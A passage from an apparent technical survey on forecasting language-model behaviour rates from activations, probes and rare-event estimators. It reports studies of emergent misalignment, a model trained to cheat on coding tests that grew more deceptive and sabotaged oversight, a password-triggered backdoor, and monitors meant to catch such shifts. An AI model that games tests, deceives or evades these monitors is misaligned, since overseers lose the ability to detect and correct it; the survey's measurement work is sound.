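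The weighting can fail if the classifier separates the two populations too well. An activation with thousands of numbers usually reflects the system prompt, the language and the formatting, any of which may identify the population almost perfectly. Most source prompts then have weights near zero, and a few have very large ones. If 1,999 prompts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 500, the effective sample size is about 25. The difference the classifier found may also be unrelated to the behaviour.

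Capping the weights prevents a single prompt from dominating, but it pulls the forecast towards the source rate. Another option is to weight only on features that predict the behaviour. In the extreme case, the only feature is the score, as in Pinterest's measurement system. This keeps the weights moderate, but the forecast then depends on the score's calibration holding in the new population.

### What unlabelled prompts cannot settle

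Suppose the rate for medicine is 9% among the target users instead of 6%. The true overall rate is 0.15 + 0.60 + 3.60 = 4.35%. The target prompts still divide 30/30/40, so the reweighted forecast is still 3.15%, and reweighting the three groups cannot reveal the error. With 2,000 source prompts, the 95% interval is 1.8% to 4.5%, which includes the true rate. With 20,000, the developer would be more confident in the wrong forecast, because the interval would shrink to 2.7% to 3.6%, which excludes the true rate.

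In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for a classifier's accuracy. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to determine the target accuracy only if an assumption specifies how labels depend on features in the target. Otherwise, two target populations can have identical unlabelled data but different accuracies, and any method that uses only that data must give the same estimate for both.

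A method can still be useful if its assumptions hold often enough in practice. Garg and colleagues propose one called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 15% of held-out source examples. The method finds the confidence level that 15% of those examples fall below. If 25% of the target examples fall below the same level, it predicts a 25% error rate on the target. In tests on several datasets, mostly of images, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But its errors were large when the test images came from subpopulations absent from the training data, and a new user population may well differ from the original one in a similar way.

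For behaviour rates, the method amounts to counting flagged prompts, with the threshold set so that the count equals the number of prompts that show the behaviour in the source population. Like the plain count discussed earlier, the resulting estimate can be several times too high if the behaviour is much rarer in the target population.

Later work has refined the estimators but still relies on assumptions. *On orderings of probability vectors and unsupervised performance estimation* extends the theory of thresholded confidence and tests it on language datasets. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models before applying a threshold, so that one model's strengths can compensate for the other's weaknesses. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) distinguishes methods that summarise a model's outputs from methods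 that measure how far the new data lie from the training data. A measured distance can show that the populations differ, but not whether the behaviour rate has gone up or down.

Experiments with language models suggest that the relation between features and outcomes often changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates how often a model would agree with its own answer if asked again. A version based on token probabilities was well calibrated on data like its own, but after a transfer between mathematics datasets it was less accurate than the raw token probabilities. This is probably because the same token probability corresponded to a different rate of agreement in each dataset, which would be concept shift. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in trained predictors of correctness,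 which learn which kinds of questions are easy in one dataset. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens transferred much better, but it is available only after the model has generated the answer.

A few target labels can be more useful than many source labels. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets confidence thresholds so that a model answers only when its error rate will stay below a limit. For Qwen and Gemma models, thresholds set on one multiple-choice benchmark allowed no answers on another. For a Llama model, adding 500 labelled questions from the second benchmark raised the share of questions answered to 41.7%, but those 500 labels did at least as well without the source data. On a pair of open-question benchmarks, no strategy allowed any answers. The paper attributes this to the difference between the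 two benchmarks, but labels from the target alone also failed, so that difference can't be the whole explanation.

A method can also avoid errors by being uninformative. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should include the right one with a stated probability. A set that contains every label always meets this condition and requires no labelled data from the target population. The equivalent for a behaviour rate is an interval from 0% to 100%. An interval's width therefore matters as well as its validity, and producing a narrow, valid interval without labelled target data requires an assumption.

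### Accuracy from the spread of activations

Several researchers have looked for signs of accuracy in how a model represents or scores a whole set of inputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, use the average cosine distance between the final-layer activations of N texts:

D = [2 / N(N − 1)] Σ_{i<j} [1 − hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖‖hⱼ‖)]

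Representation dispersion is 0 if all the activations point in the same direction and 1 if every pair is at right angles. It tends to be higher for texts that the model predicts well, and this relation is stronger in deeper layers.

To test whether dispersion also indicates correct answers, Li and colleagues divided benchmark questions into those a model had answered correctly and those it had got wrong. They then assembled sets of 100 questions, varying the share of correct answers between sets from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For several Llama models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, dispersion rose steadily with the share of correct answers.

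Such a curve may not give reliable accuracy estimates for new users, because each curve came from a single benchmark, while a new population also changes the range of topics. Suppose that two programming prompts or two medical prompts are 0.3 apart on average, and a programming prompt and a medical prompt are 0.7 apart. A population that sends only programming prompts has a dispersion of 0.3, while one that sends equal numbers of both has a dispersion of 0.5, even if the model is equally accurate on both topics. Li and colleagues describe dispersion as a sign of relative difficulty, not a calibrated predictor of accuracy. Dispersion could still help a developer choose which new prompts to grade first.

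Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, used model outputs instead of activations. They asked four models to predict outcomes from tables of survey, medical, financial and other data, in 316 tasks from 31 datasets. The distribution of a model's predictions on unlabelled rows helped predict how well it would rank the cases. The models' ratings of their own skill were less reliable.

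In many tasks, the stated probabilities were too high or too low throughout, even where the model ranked the cases well. Success on one task was also weak evidence of success on other tasks with the same data. For GPT-4o mini, 81% of the variation in AUROC was between tasks within a dataset, and 19% was between datasets. By analogy, a forecast that works for one behaviour in medical conversations may not work for another behaviour in the same conversations. The analogy is loose, because these tasks are very different from forecasting a chat model's behaviour.

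### Users differ in more than their topics

Two users can ask the same question and get different answers because earlier turns, stored memories or the system prompt contain clues about who they are. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model infers that the user is French and gives the rate against the euro.

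Choi and colleagues at Transluce trained decoders to read such inferences from the activations of two Llama 3.1 models. Each decoder started as a copy of the model it would study. It takes the model's activations and a question, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user, and answers in words. The training data were synthetic prompts for which the model's answers clearly relied on an assumption about the user. This assumption is the model's "revealed belief", and it may be wrong.

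They tested the decoder for the 8-billion-parameter model on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had described themselves in a survey. The decoder's reading matched the user's stated gender in 61% of conversations and the model's revealed belief in 73%. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on stated gender. These figures cover only conversations in which two test requests, for a biography box and an obituary, revealed the same belief. Other requests were unusable because they strongly biased the model's answers. For example, when asked for a story about the user, the Llama models almost always wrote about a woman.

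The trait a model infers about a user matters more for a forecast than the user's true trait, because the model can act only on what its input contains. A developer who reweights by gender or country from a customer database may therefore be using the wrong variable. Reweighting based on activations could work better, but Choi and colleagues did not use activations to forecast a population's behaviour rate.

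How well a trait can be read from activations depends on the text. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions in the activations of several open chat models that correspond to traits of the user. According to the study's 2025 poster, probes trained only on synthetic conversations identified the self-reported gender of Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. This is higher than the 61% on PRISM, and the difference may come from the texts or the methods.

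A model's inferences about its users also affect its recommendations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on synthetic dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class, then applied the probes to users who mentioned only an occupation. In Qwen3 14B, the gender the probe read from the activations had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. Adding or subtracting the probes' directions during generation changed the models' guesses about the user's name and family origin, so the models use these directions for at least some tasks.

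In another test, GPT-5 chose between pairs of occupations for a user whose favourite sports were listed in its system prompt, as if from memory. It recommended the stereotypically male occupation in 82.7% of cases when the sports were associated with men and 62.5% when they were associated with women. The overall rate would be 72.6% with equal numbers of both kinds of user, but 66.5% if 80% of users had sports associated with women. A forecast weighted only by topic would miss this change, because every user asked for career advice.

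How users reveal the trait also matters. GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". Measuring only such requests would make gender-dependent career advice look almost nonexistent, although GPT-5 gave it when the clue was a sport. The study does not link probe scores to these career rates, because the probes came from open models and the rates came from GPT-5, whose activations the researchers could not record.

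Some models respond differently to particular people. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, invented employees of the same organisations, other celebrities and ordinary Americans, on tasks with no direct connection to the user. With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. The drop was larger for some individuals, reaching 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, her identity lowered this confidence in 22. Many evaluations use invented names, so they could not detect this effect. The effect is negligible in a forecast over millions of users, but it could matter in a forecast for a government office or a safety institute whose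 staff the model recognises.

Hidden differences between users can also explain why the medical rate in the earlier example rose from 6% to 9%. Suppose patients get an invented reference in 5% of answers and clinicians in 10%, because clinicians ask for literature more often. If patients write 80% of the source population's medical prompts and clinicians write 20%, the rate is 6%. If the target population has the reverse proportions, the rate is 9%. The apparent concept shift is then covariate shift, and a developer who can tell patients from clinicians, using activations or account records, can split the group and recover the true overall rate of 4.35%.

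The split makes the forecast less precise, because the source contains only 40 prompts from clinicians and each now has a weight of 16. The effective sample size falls from 918 to about 346, and the standard error rises from 0.71 to 1.5 percentage points. However, the forecast from the fine grouping is unbiased, unlike the one from the coarse grouping. Grading a few hundred more answers to clinicians would make the fine forecast more precise, while adding prompts with the old mix of patients and clinicians would not correct the bias in the coarse one.

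### An accurate average with wrong group rates

A forecast can also be right for the whole population and wrong for most of its members. In this case, the reweighted forecast of 3.15% matches the target exactly:

| Group | Target share | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 30% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Programming | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Medicine | 40% | 6% | 4.5% |
| All | 100% | 3.15% | 3.15% |

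General users see the behaviour five times as often as forecast, but the overestimate for medicine hides this error in the overall rate. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* makes the same point about prediction sets. Their overall coverage is a weighted average, so it does not guarantee coverage for each class.

Zhong and colleagues found a pattern like this in how Claude handled borderline requests. On average, it refused well-known AI figures about as often as other users, but its treatment of individuals differed. Compared with ordinary users, Claude treated the linguist Emily Bender with suspicion 14 percentage points more often and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. It treated Askell with suspicion 7.3 points less often and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. The study tested each identity on 100 requests,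 and the most extreme results among 280 identities are likely to be partly due to luck, so the true differences may be smaller.

Small groups are the easiest to overlook. If a group sends 1% of the prompts and has a behaviour rate of 20%, compared with 2% for everyone else, the overall rate is 2.18%. Few forecasts are precise enough to distinguish that from 2%. A random sample of 1,000 graded answers would include about ten from the group, and the chance that none of the ten would show the behaviour is roughly one in nine. Grading 200 answers from the group would estimate its rate to within about 5.5 percentage points.

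Developers should therefore decide before the forecast which groups need their own rates, and grade enough answers from each. If they search through 50 groups afterwards, two or three will probably fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, even if every forecast is sound. Sampling small groups more heavily overrepresents them in the combined data, so to calculate the overall rate, developers must again weight each answer by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

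## Forecasting after the model has been changed

When a developer fine-tunes or replaces a model, a behaviour can become more or less common even if the same users keep sending the same prompts. The developer can run one measurement set through both versions and compare their activations on each prompt. A consistent difference might show that the behaviour rate has changed. A probe trained on the old version might also still work on the new one, in which case its average score would give the new rate. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly on models they altered deliberately, but none of their tests shows that either gives an accurate rate after an ordinary update.

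### Measuring a shift in the activations

To measure whether a model has moved towards some trait, such as flattery, a developer can follow five steps:

1. Instruct the old version to show the trait, then to show its opposite, and record the activations in both cases.
2. Subtract the second average from the first and rescale the result to length one. This vector d is the trait direction.
3. Run the measurement set through both versions without those instructions, and average each version's activations at the same layer and token position.
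4. Calculate the shift Δs = (h̄_new − h̄_old)·d, where h̄_new and h̄_old are the two averages.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several versions with measured behaviour rates, and fit a formula that predicts the rate from the shift.

A small measurement set is enough for step 4, because both versions process the same prompts. Suppose the projections onto d have a standard deviation of 5 across prompts, but each prompt's change from one version to the next has a standard deviation of 1. With 115 prompts, the standard error of the average shift is 1/√115 ≈ 0.09. With a separate sample of 115 prompts for each version, it would be 0.66.

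Anthropic's work on "persona vectors" (2025) made this approach well known. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes it, the researchers contrasted a model's activations under prompts to exhibit a trait with its activations under prompts to suppress it. They could use the resulting vectors to predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. *Where is the Mind?* gives a reason to expect the vectors to predict these shifts. If fine-tuning added the same vector αd to every activation, it would have the same effect as "steering", in which researchers add αd while the model generates text. The shift Δs would then equal α.

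Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. They recorded activations at the prompt's last token, then measured the shifts on 115 other prompts that did not mention the traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) finds its directions by averaging activations over the answer tokens instead, so the model has to generate answers first.

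### Warning signs before an ordinary test

Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in nine areas, including programming, health and law. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

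"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into a very large number of components, only a few of which are active at a time. This meant that no trait had to be chosen in advance. From 2.1 million components, the researchers picked the 1,000 that rose most after harmful fine-tuning, then used steering to test which of them caused or suppressed misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in this component separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

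The ranking of components already drew on nine of the misaligned models, so the comparison was not a test on held-out models. Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant components, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the models compared were all briefly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, and the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for.

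The internal signal rose with less bad training data than it took for the ordinary test to show a problem. When 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona component was already substantially more active, but the misalignment test still gave 0%. Misalignment appeared in the test at 25% bad answers for health advice and at 75% for code. These were separate models trained on different mixtures, not successive stages of one training run. The models trained on 5% bad data may have misbehaved at a low rate that the 44 prompts missed, or not at all.

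A developer cannot tell from a rise in the component which behaviour has become more common. The component was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the misalignment test, but this kind of training increased deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests. Steering with the component increased recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, so a developer would need a different signal to forecast factual errors.

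Nghiem and colleagues tested when a monitor raises its alarm during training runs. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each model, they used 12 runs on four datasets to fit a formula that predicts the misalignment rate from the seven shifts. They then applied it to 36 runs on three other datasets, saving 13 versions of the model per run, or 468 in total. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%. It missed 1.8% of the 217 versions whose measured rate was above 6% and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest, about nine errors in total. In 20 of the 24 runs where the measured rate crossed 6%, the alarm came at or before that point.

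This is the strongest result for activation shifts, but it amounts to far fewer than 468 independent tests because the versions come from 12 combinations of model and dataset. One of the three datasets did not produce misalignment in these models. Each formula was trained on other runs of the same model, so the monitor was tested on new datasets but not on new models. Nghiem and colleagues also tried two 14-billion-parameter models and other training methods. They found that the signal could persist, but warn that the monitor may need recalibration after such changes.

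### Why a shift does not give a rate

Two versions of a model with similar shifts can behave differently. Across Nghiem and colleagues' training runs, a single direction in the space of the seven traits explained 78.6% of the variation in the shifts. Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B moved about equally far along it, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The full set of seven shifts did distinguish the two runs. On the Llama and Gemma models, training on harmless mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but not as far. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the size of the shift levelled off within ten training steps, so it no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed.

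An average shift also doesn't show how the change is spread over prompts. Suppose every prompt starts with an elicitation probability of 1%, and a shift of 1 along d adds 1 to the weighted sum inside the sigmoid. If every prompt shifts by 0.2, the behaviour rate rises to 1.2%. If 5% of the prompts shift by 4 and the rest don't shift, the average shift is again 0.2, but the rate rises to 2.7%. Projecting each prompt's shift onto d separately would reveal the difference.

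The altered models in these studies also differ greatly from ordinary updates. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. A formula fitted to changes of that size may rank versions correctly but be unable to distinguish a rate of 0.10% from one of 0.15%. Similarly, with Nghiem and colleagues' alarm threshold of 6%, even a perfect alarm would miss a rise in misbehaviour from 0.01% to 5%, a 500-fold increase.

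Ordinary updates also change several behaviours at once. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning and other methods to try to increase 24 traits, one at a time, in three models, and measured all the traits each time. Untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made the models comply with more harmful requests.

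Hunter and colleagues predicted the side effects of fine-tuning without using activations. The best method was to repeat the same fine-tuning on the other models, which gave a rank correlation of 0.71 with the observed changes. Instructing the model in its system prompt to show the trait gave 0.58, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35. A developer could try the system prompt before any training, so a method based on activation shifts should at least beat it. Even the 0.71 measures only how well the method ordered the changes, not how well it predicted their size, and Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation remains hard to predict.

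The formula in step 5 should therefore come from ordinary updates, and few developers have enough of them. Ten released versions provide nine updates. A linear formula with seven shifts and a constant has eight coefficients, and it would explain about 88% of the variation in nine past changes even if the shifts were pure noise. Using one shift chosen in advance would reduce this problem, but it would miss whatever the other six could detect.

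### Reusing a probe after an update

A probe trained on the old version doesn't need a history of updates if its weights still suit the new activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze them and applied them to updated versions of the same models. The twelve kinds of update included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuning with LoRA. AUROC fell by at least 0.05, Duan's threshold for a large drop, in about 2% of tests after quantization, 43% after LoRA, and 54% after LoRA on top of a quantized model.

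The result depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. The table covers all kinds of update together.

| Property of the prompt | Median AUROC before | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful request | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Truly unsafe, not merely alarming | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

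Tsatsos got a more favourable result. He trained his probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models built from its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation (fine-tuning the base model on another model's written reasoning). On new prompts from the same collection, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the angle did not predict the change in AUROC.

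The two studies agree better than they first appear to, because Tsatsos's prompts come from XSTest, the collection Duan used for the last row of the table, where large drops were rare. XSTest probes seem unusually durable, and probes for narrower properties may not be. None of Tsatsos's eight successor models was used to build the probes, but the eight came from only two base-model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and one distillation recipe.

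A probe's scores can shift even when its AUROC is stable. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% when applied to the base models and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled ones. A developer who counted flags would have reported more harmful requests even though the prompts were identical.

A more basic difficulty is that a behaviour forecast can be wrong after an update even if the probe still classifies the prompt perfectly. Duan and Tsatsos tested probes for properties of the prompt, which don't change when the model does. An update doesn't change whether a prompt asks for personal information, but it may double the chance that the model refuses. A forecast based on the probe would then give the old refusal rate.

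A forecast that uses Duan's repair method can miss a change in behaviour. The method runs unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fits a linear map that turns the new activations back into the old ones, so that the old probe works on them. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. But suppose a developer fits such a map by least squares with a constant term and uses it to forecast refusals. On the prompts used for fitting, the mapped activations will have the same average as the old ones, so the probe's average weighted sum will also be the same as before the update. The map removes the shift that the trait-direction method tries to measure, so the forecast will stay close to the old refusal rate even if the new version refuses twice as often.

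### Comparing models with different activations

When the developer replaces the model altogether, the new activations may have a different length, and even activations of equal length use unrelated coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, therefore describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor examples, a₁ to a_k, that every model processes:

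r(x) = (θ(g(x), g(a₁)), …, θ(g(x), g(a_k))), with θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

Here g(x) joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, and θ is the angle between two such vectors. With 300 anchors, each text has 300 angles, whatever the model's size. Rotating all of a model's activations together leaves the angles unchanged. A probe trained on one model's angles can score another model's angles without new labels.

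In one test, the probes used the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to a mathematics problem to predict whether the solution would be correct. Bakker and Louizos trained them on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. When the model stayed the same, the AUROC was 0.753 for probes on angles and 0.630 for ordinary probes. When the probes were also tested on a model left out of training, with each of four models left out in turn, probes on angles still reached 0.705.

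For multiple-choice questions and unsafe answers, the researchers used a group of six models, two of which were also in the mathematics group, and again held out each in turn. They then tested models from outside the group used for each task:

| What the probe predicts | Same model | Held-out model from the group | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in a multiple-choice question | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
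| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails prompts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Correct solution to a MATH problem | 0.82 | 0.78 | – | – | 0.52 |

The last figure for GPT-OSS-20B is barely above chance, although a probe trained on that model's own activations reached 0.79. Its activations therefore contain the information in a form that the older models' probes cannot use. The results for unsafe answers are also less relevant to forecasting than they look, because those probes read the finished answer. The AUROC for these results is imprecise because the newer models gave unsafe answers to the BeaverTails prompts only 1.0% to 4.8% of the time.

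The problem with Duan's repair remains even if the probe uses angles. If an update changes what the model does but not the angles between its activations, the probe's forecast stays the same.

Other attempts to transfer information between models have had mixed results. He and Jiralerspong found that their metamodels could forecast the average answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from Qwen2.5's prompt activations almost as accurately as from the target model's own. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a sycophancy direction taken from another model early in its training, after 12.6 billion tokens, increased sycophancy in the finished base model of Apertus-8B. But *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) mapped directions for behaviours such as self-correction from one 7-billion-parameter model to another, and steering with them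 had no consistent effect on how often the behaviours occurred. A developer would therefore have to test each direction in the new model.

Some researchers compare whole models by general statistics of their activations, which avoids having to match directions. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, profiled eight open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One of their three measures is the lowest average uncertainty about the next token. The other two describe how widely the activations spread. For example, the participation ratio is

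PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / (K Σ λᵢ²)

where λ₁ to λ_K are the variances of the activations along K perpendicular directions. If 10 of 100 directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 0.1.

Only one of the nine correlations between these measures and three benchmark scores was statistically significant, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not adjust for having tested nine. The strongest correlations were about −0.75, but with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of that size runs from about −0.95 to −0.10. Model size may explain part of the correlation, because larger models tended to have both lower uncertainty and higher benchmark scores. The profiles could help a developer notice that a new model works differently from the old one, but they contain nothing specific to refusals, flattery or any other single behaviour whose rate the developer might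 want to forecast.

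## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in the sample

Probes, calibration and corrected averages all depend on graded answers that show the behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers will probably not appear in the graded sample. It can still matter, because a service that gives a billion answers will produce it about a thousand times.

### What a count of zero proves

If the behaviour rate is R, the chance that n independent answers contain no case is (1 − R)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing solves

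(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because ln 0.05 is close to −3. An evaluator who finds no cases in 10,000 answers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion answers, that allows anything from no cases to 300,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million answers without a single case.

In practice the bound is often weaker. If the grader misses half of all cases, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The bound also requires independent answers. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the behaviour depends entirely on the prompt. The sample then contains only 100 independent observations, so the bound is 3%.

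Prediction-powered inference doesn't help either. When every label is zero, its correction cancels the probe's average prediction, so the estimate is close to zero whatever the true rate is.

An evaluator can still use a probe to choose which prompts to test. If 3,000 graded answers to the top-scoring 1% of prompts contain no cases, the rate among those prompts is below 0.1%, so they contribute less than 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. The other 99% of prompts need a separate bound, because low scores from a probe trained on few or no real cases give little reason to assume they are safe.

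### Recombining activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether activations could be used to estimate the probability of an output that never appears in the sample. They studied a very simple behaviour, in which the model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next. The inputs were random strings of 21 to 34 tokens from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words, with almost every token drawn independently of the rest. The models always chose the top-ranked token, so all the randomness came from the inputs, whereas in a chat service, sampling the answer would add more randomness.

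Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, has five steps:

1. Run n random inputs and record each final activation, just before the model converts it into a score for every token.
2. Choose a direction in activation space that moves the model towards the target token.
3. Split each activation into the part along this direction and the remainder, after a rescaling that makes the two parts uncorrelated.
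4. Combine every first part with every remainder, which turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones.
5. Report the share of synthetic activations for which the target token would rank first.

Suppose four inputs give the pairs (6, 3), (0, 3), (3, 6) and (3, 0), and the target token ranks first when the two numbers add up to more than 10. The sums are 9, 3, 9 and 3, so the token never appears. Recombining each first number with each second number gives 16 pairs. Only one of them, (6, 6), has a sum above 10, so the estimate is 1 in 16.

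Wu and Hilton tested the method on transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each source through each model to measure the true probabilities, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could make only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. A sample of that size would contain no instances of most of these tokens, but the method can produce 4.3 billion synthetic activations from 65,536 real ones, which is enough in principle to detect a probability of 1 in a billion.

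Importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Both did better than giving the same estimate for every token or fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the rare output is common, and then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the new one, then

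probability of the output = average over inputs drawn from Q of [P(x) / Q(x)] · y(x)

where y(x) is 1 if the output appears and 0 otherwise. Suppose an output has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the evaluator finds a distribution under which one input in ten produces it. Among 1,000 such inputs, about 100 produce the output, with an average weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The weights work like those for reweighting a population, but here the evaluator is free to choose the second distribution.

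Wu and Hilton constructed that distribution in two ways. The first made each token more common the more it raised the target's score. The second changed an input one token at a time in a random walk that favoured high target scores. The first was better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, where they believe combinations of tokens matter more.

Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the output, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards. No search would find an input with a given hash, but we can easily calculate the hash's probability by treating it as random. This is why they remain interested in methods that use activations, despite the test result. But both approaches would probably fail on a model that misbehaves only after a secret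 password, since activations from ordinary inputs may not reflect the password.

Applying Quadratic Logit Decomposition to a behaviour such as deception would require replacing the condition on the token with a condition on a probe's score. The method would then estimate how often the probe flags the behaviour, and if the behaviour is very rare, most of those flags would probably be false positives.

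### When an overestimate is the safer error

Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. In the example with four pairs, the correlation is zero, but a 6 in one position always occurred with a 3 in the other. If that is true of all inputs, the sum never exceeds 9, and the correct estimate is zero, not 1 in 16. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test on the same three models and found a bias of this kind. Quadratic Logit Decomposition mostly gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

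One proposed alternative is based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds. The probability of passing all six is one in a million. Under ideal conditions, using 1,000 activations per stage would give a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million inputs to achieve the same error.

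Parulekar and Liu rate each activation by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. They begin with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, discard those rated below the current threshold and replace them with copies of the survivors. Then they move the copies in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes a copy below the threshold, and raise the threshold. They repeat this until the threshold reaches zero, above which the target token ranks first. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each stage.

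The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve, but it still treats the coordinates of the rescaled activation as independent, an assumption that researchers can inspect and replace. It can also assign probability to activations that no actual text would produce.

To compare the methods, Parulekar and Liu needed a measure of error that suits very small probabilities. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability r and an estimate r̂ is

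r/r̂ − ln(r/r̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats the two alike. This choice can determine which estimator looks better, as two invented estimators show:

| Estimator | Squared log₁₀ error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 times too high | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 4 times too high half the time, 4 times too low otherwise | 0.36 | 1.13 |

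Both measures are infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Parulekar and Liu's loss stays finite:

L(r, r̂) = ∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = r̂

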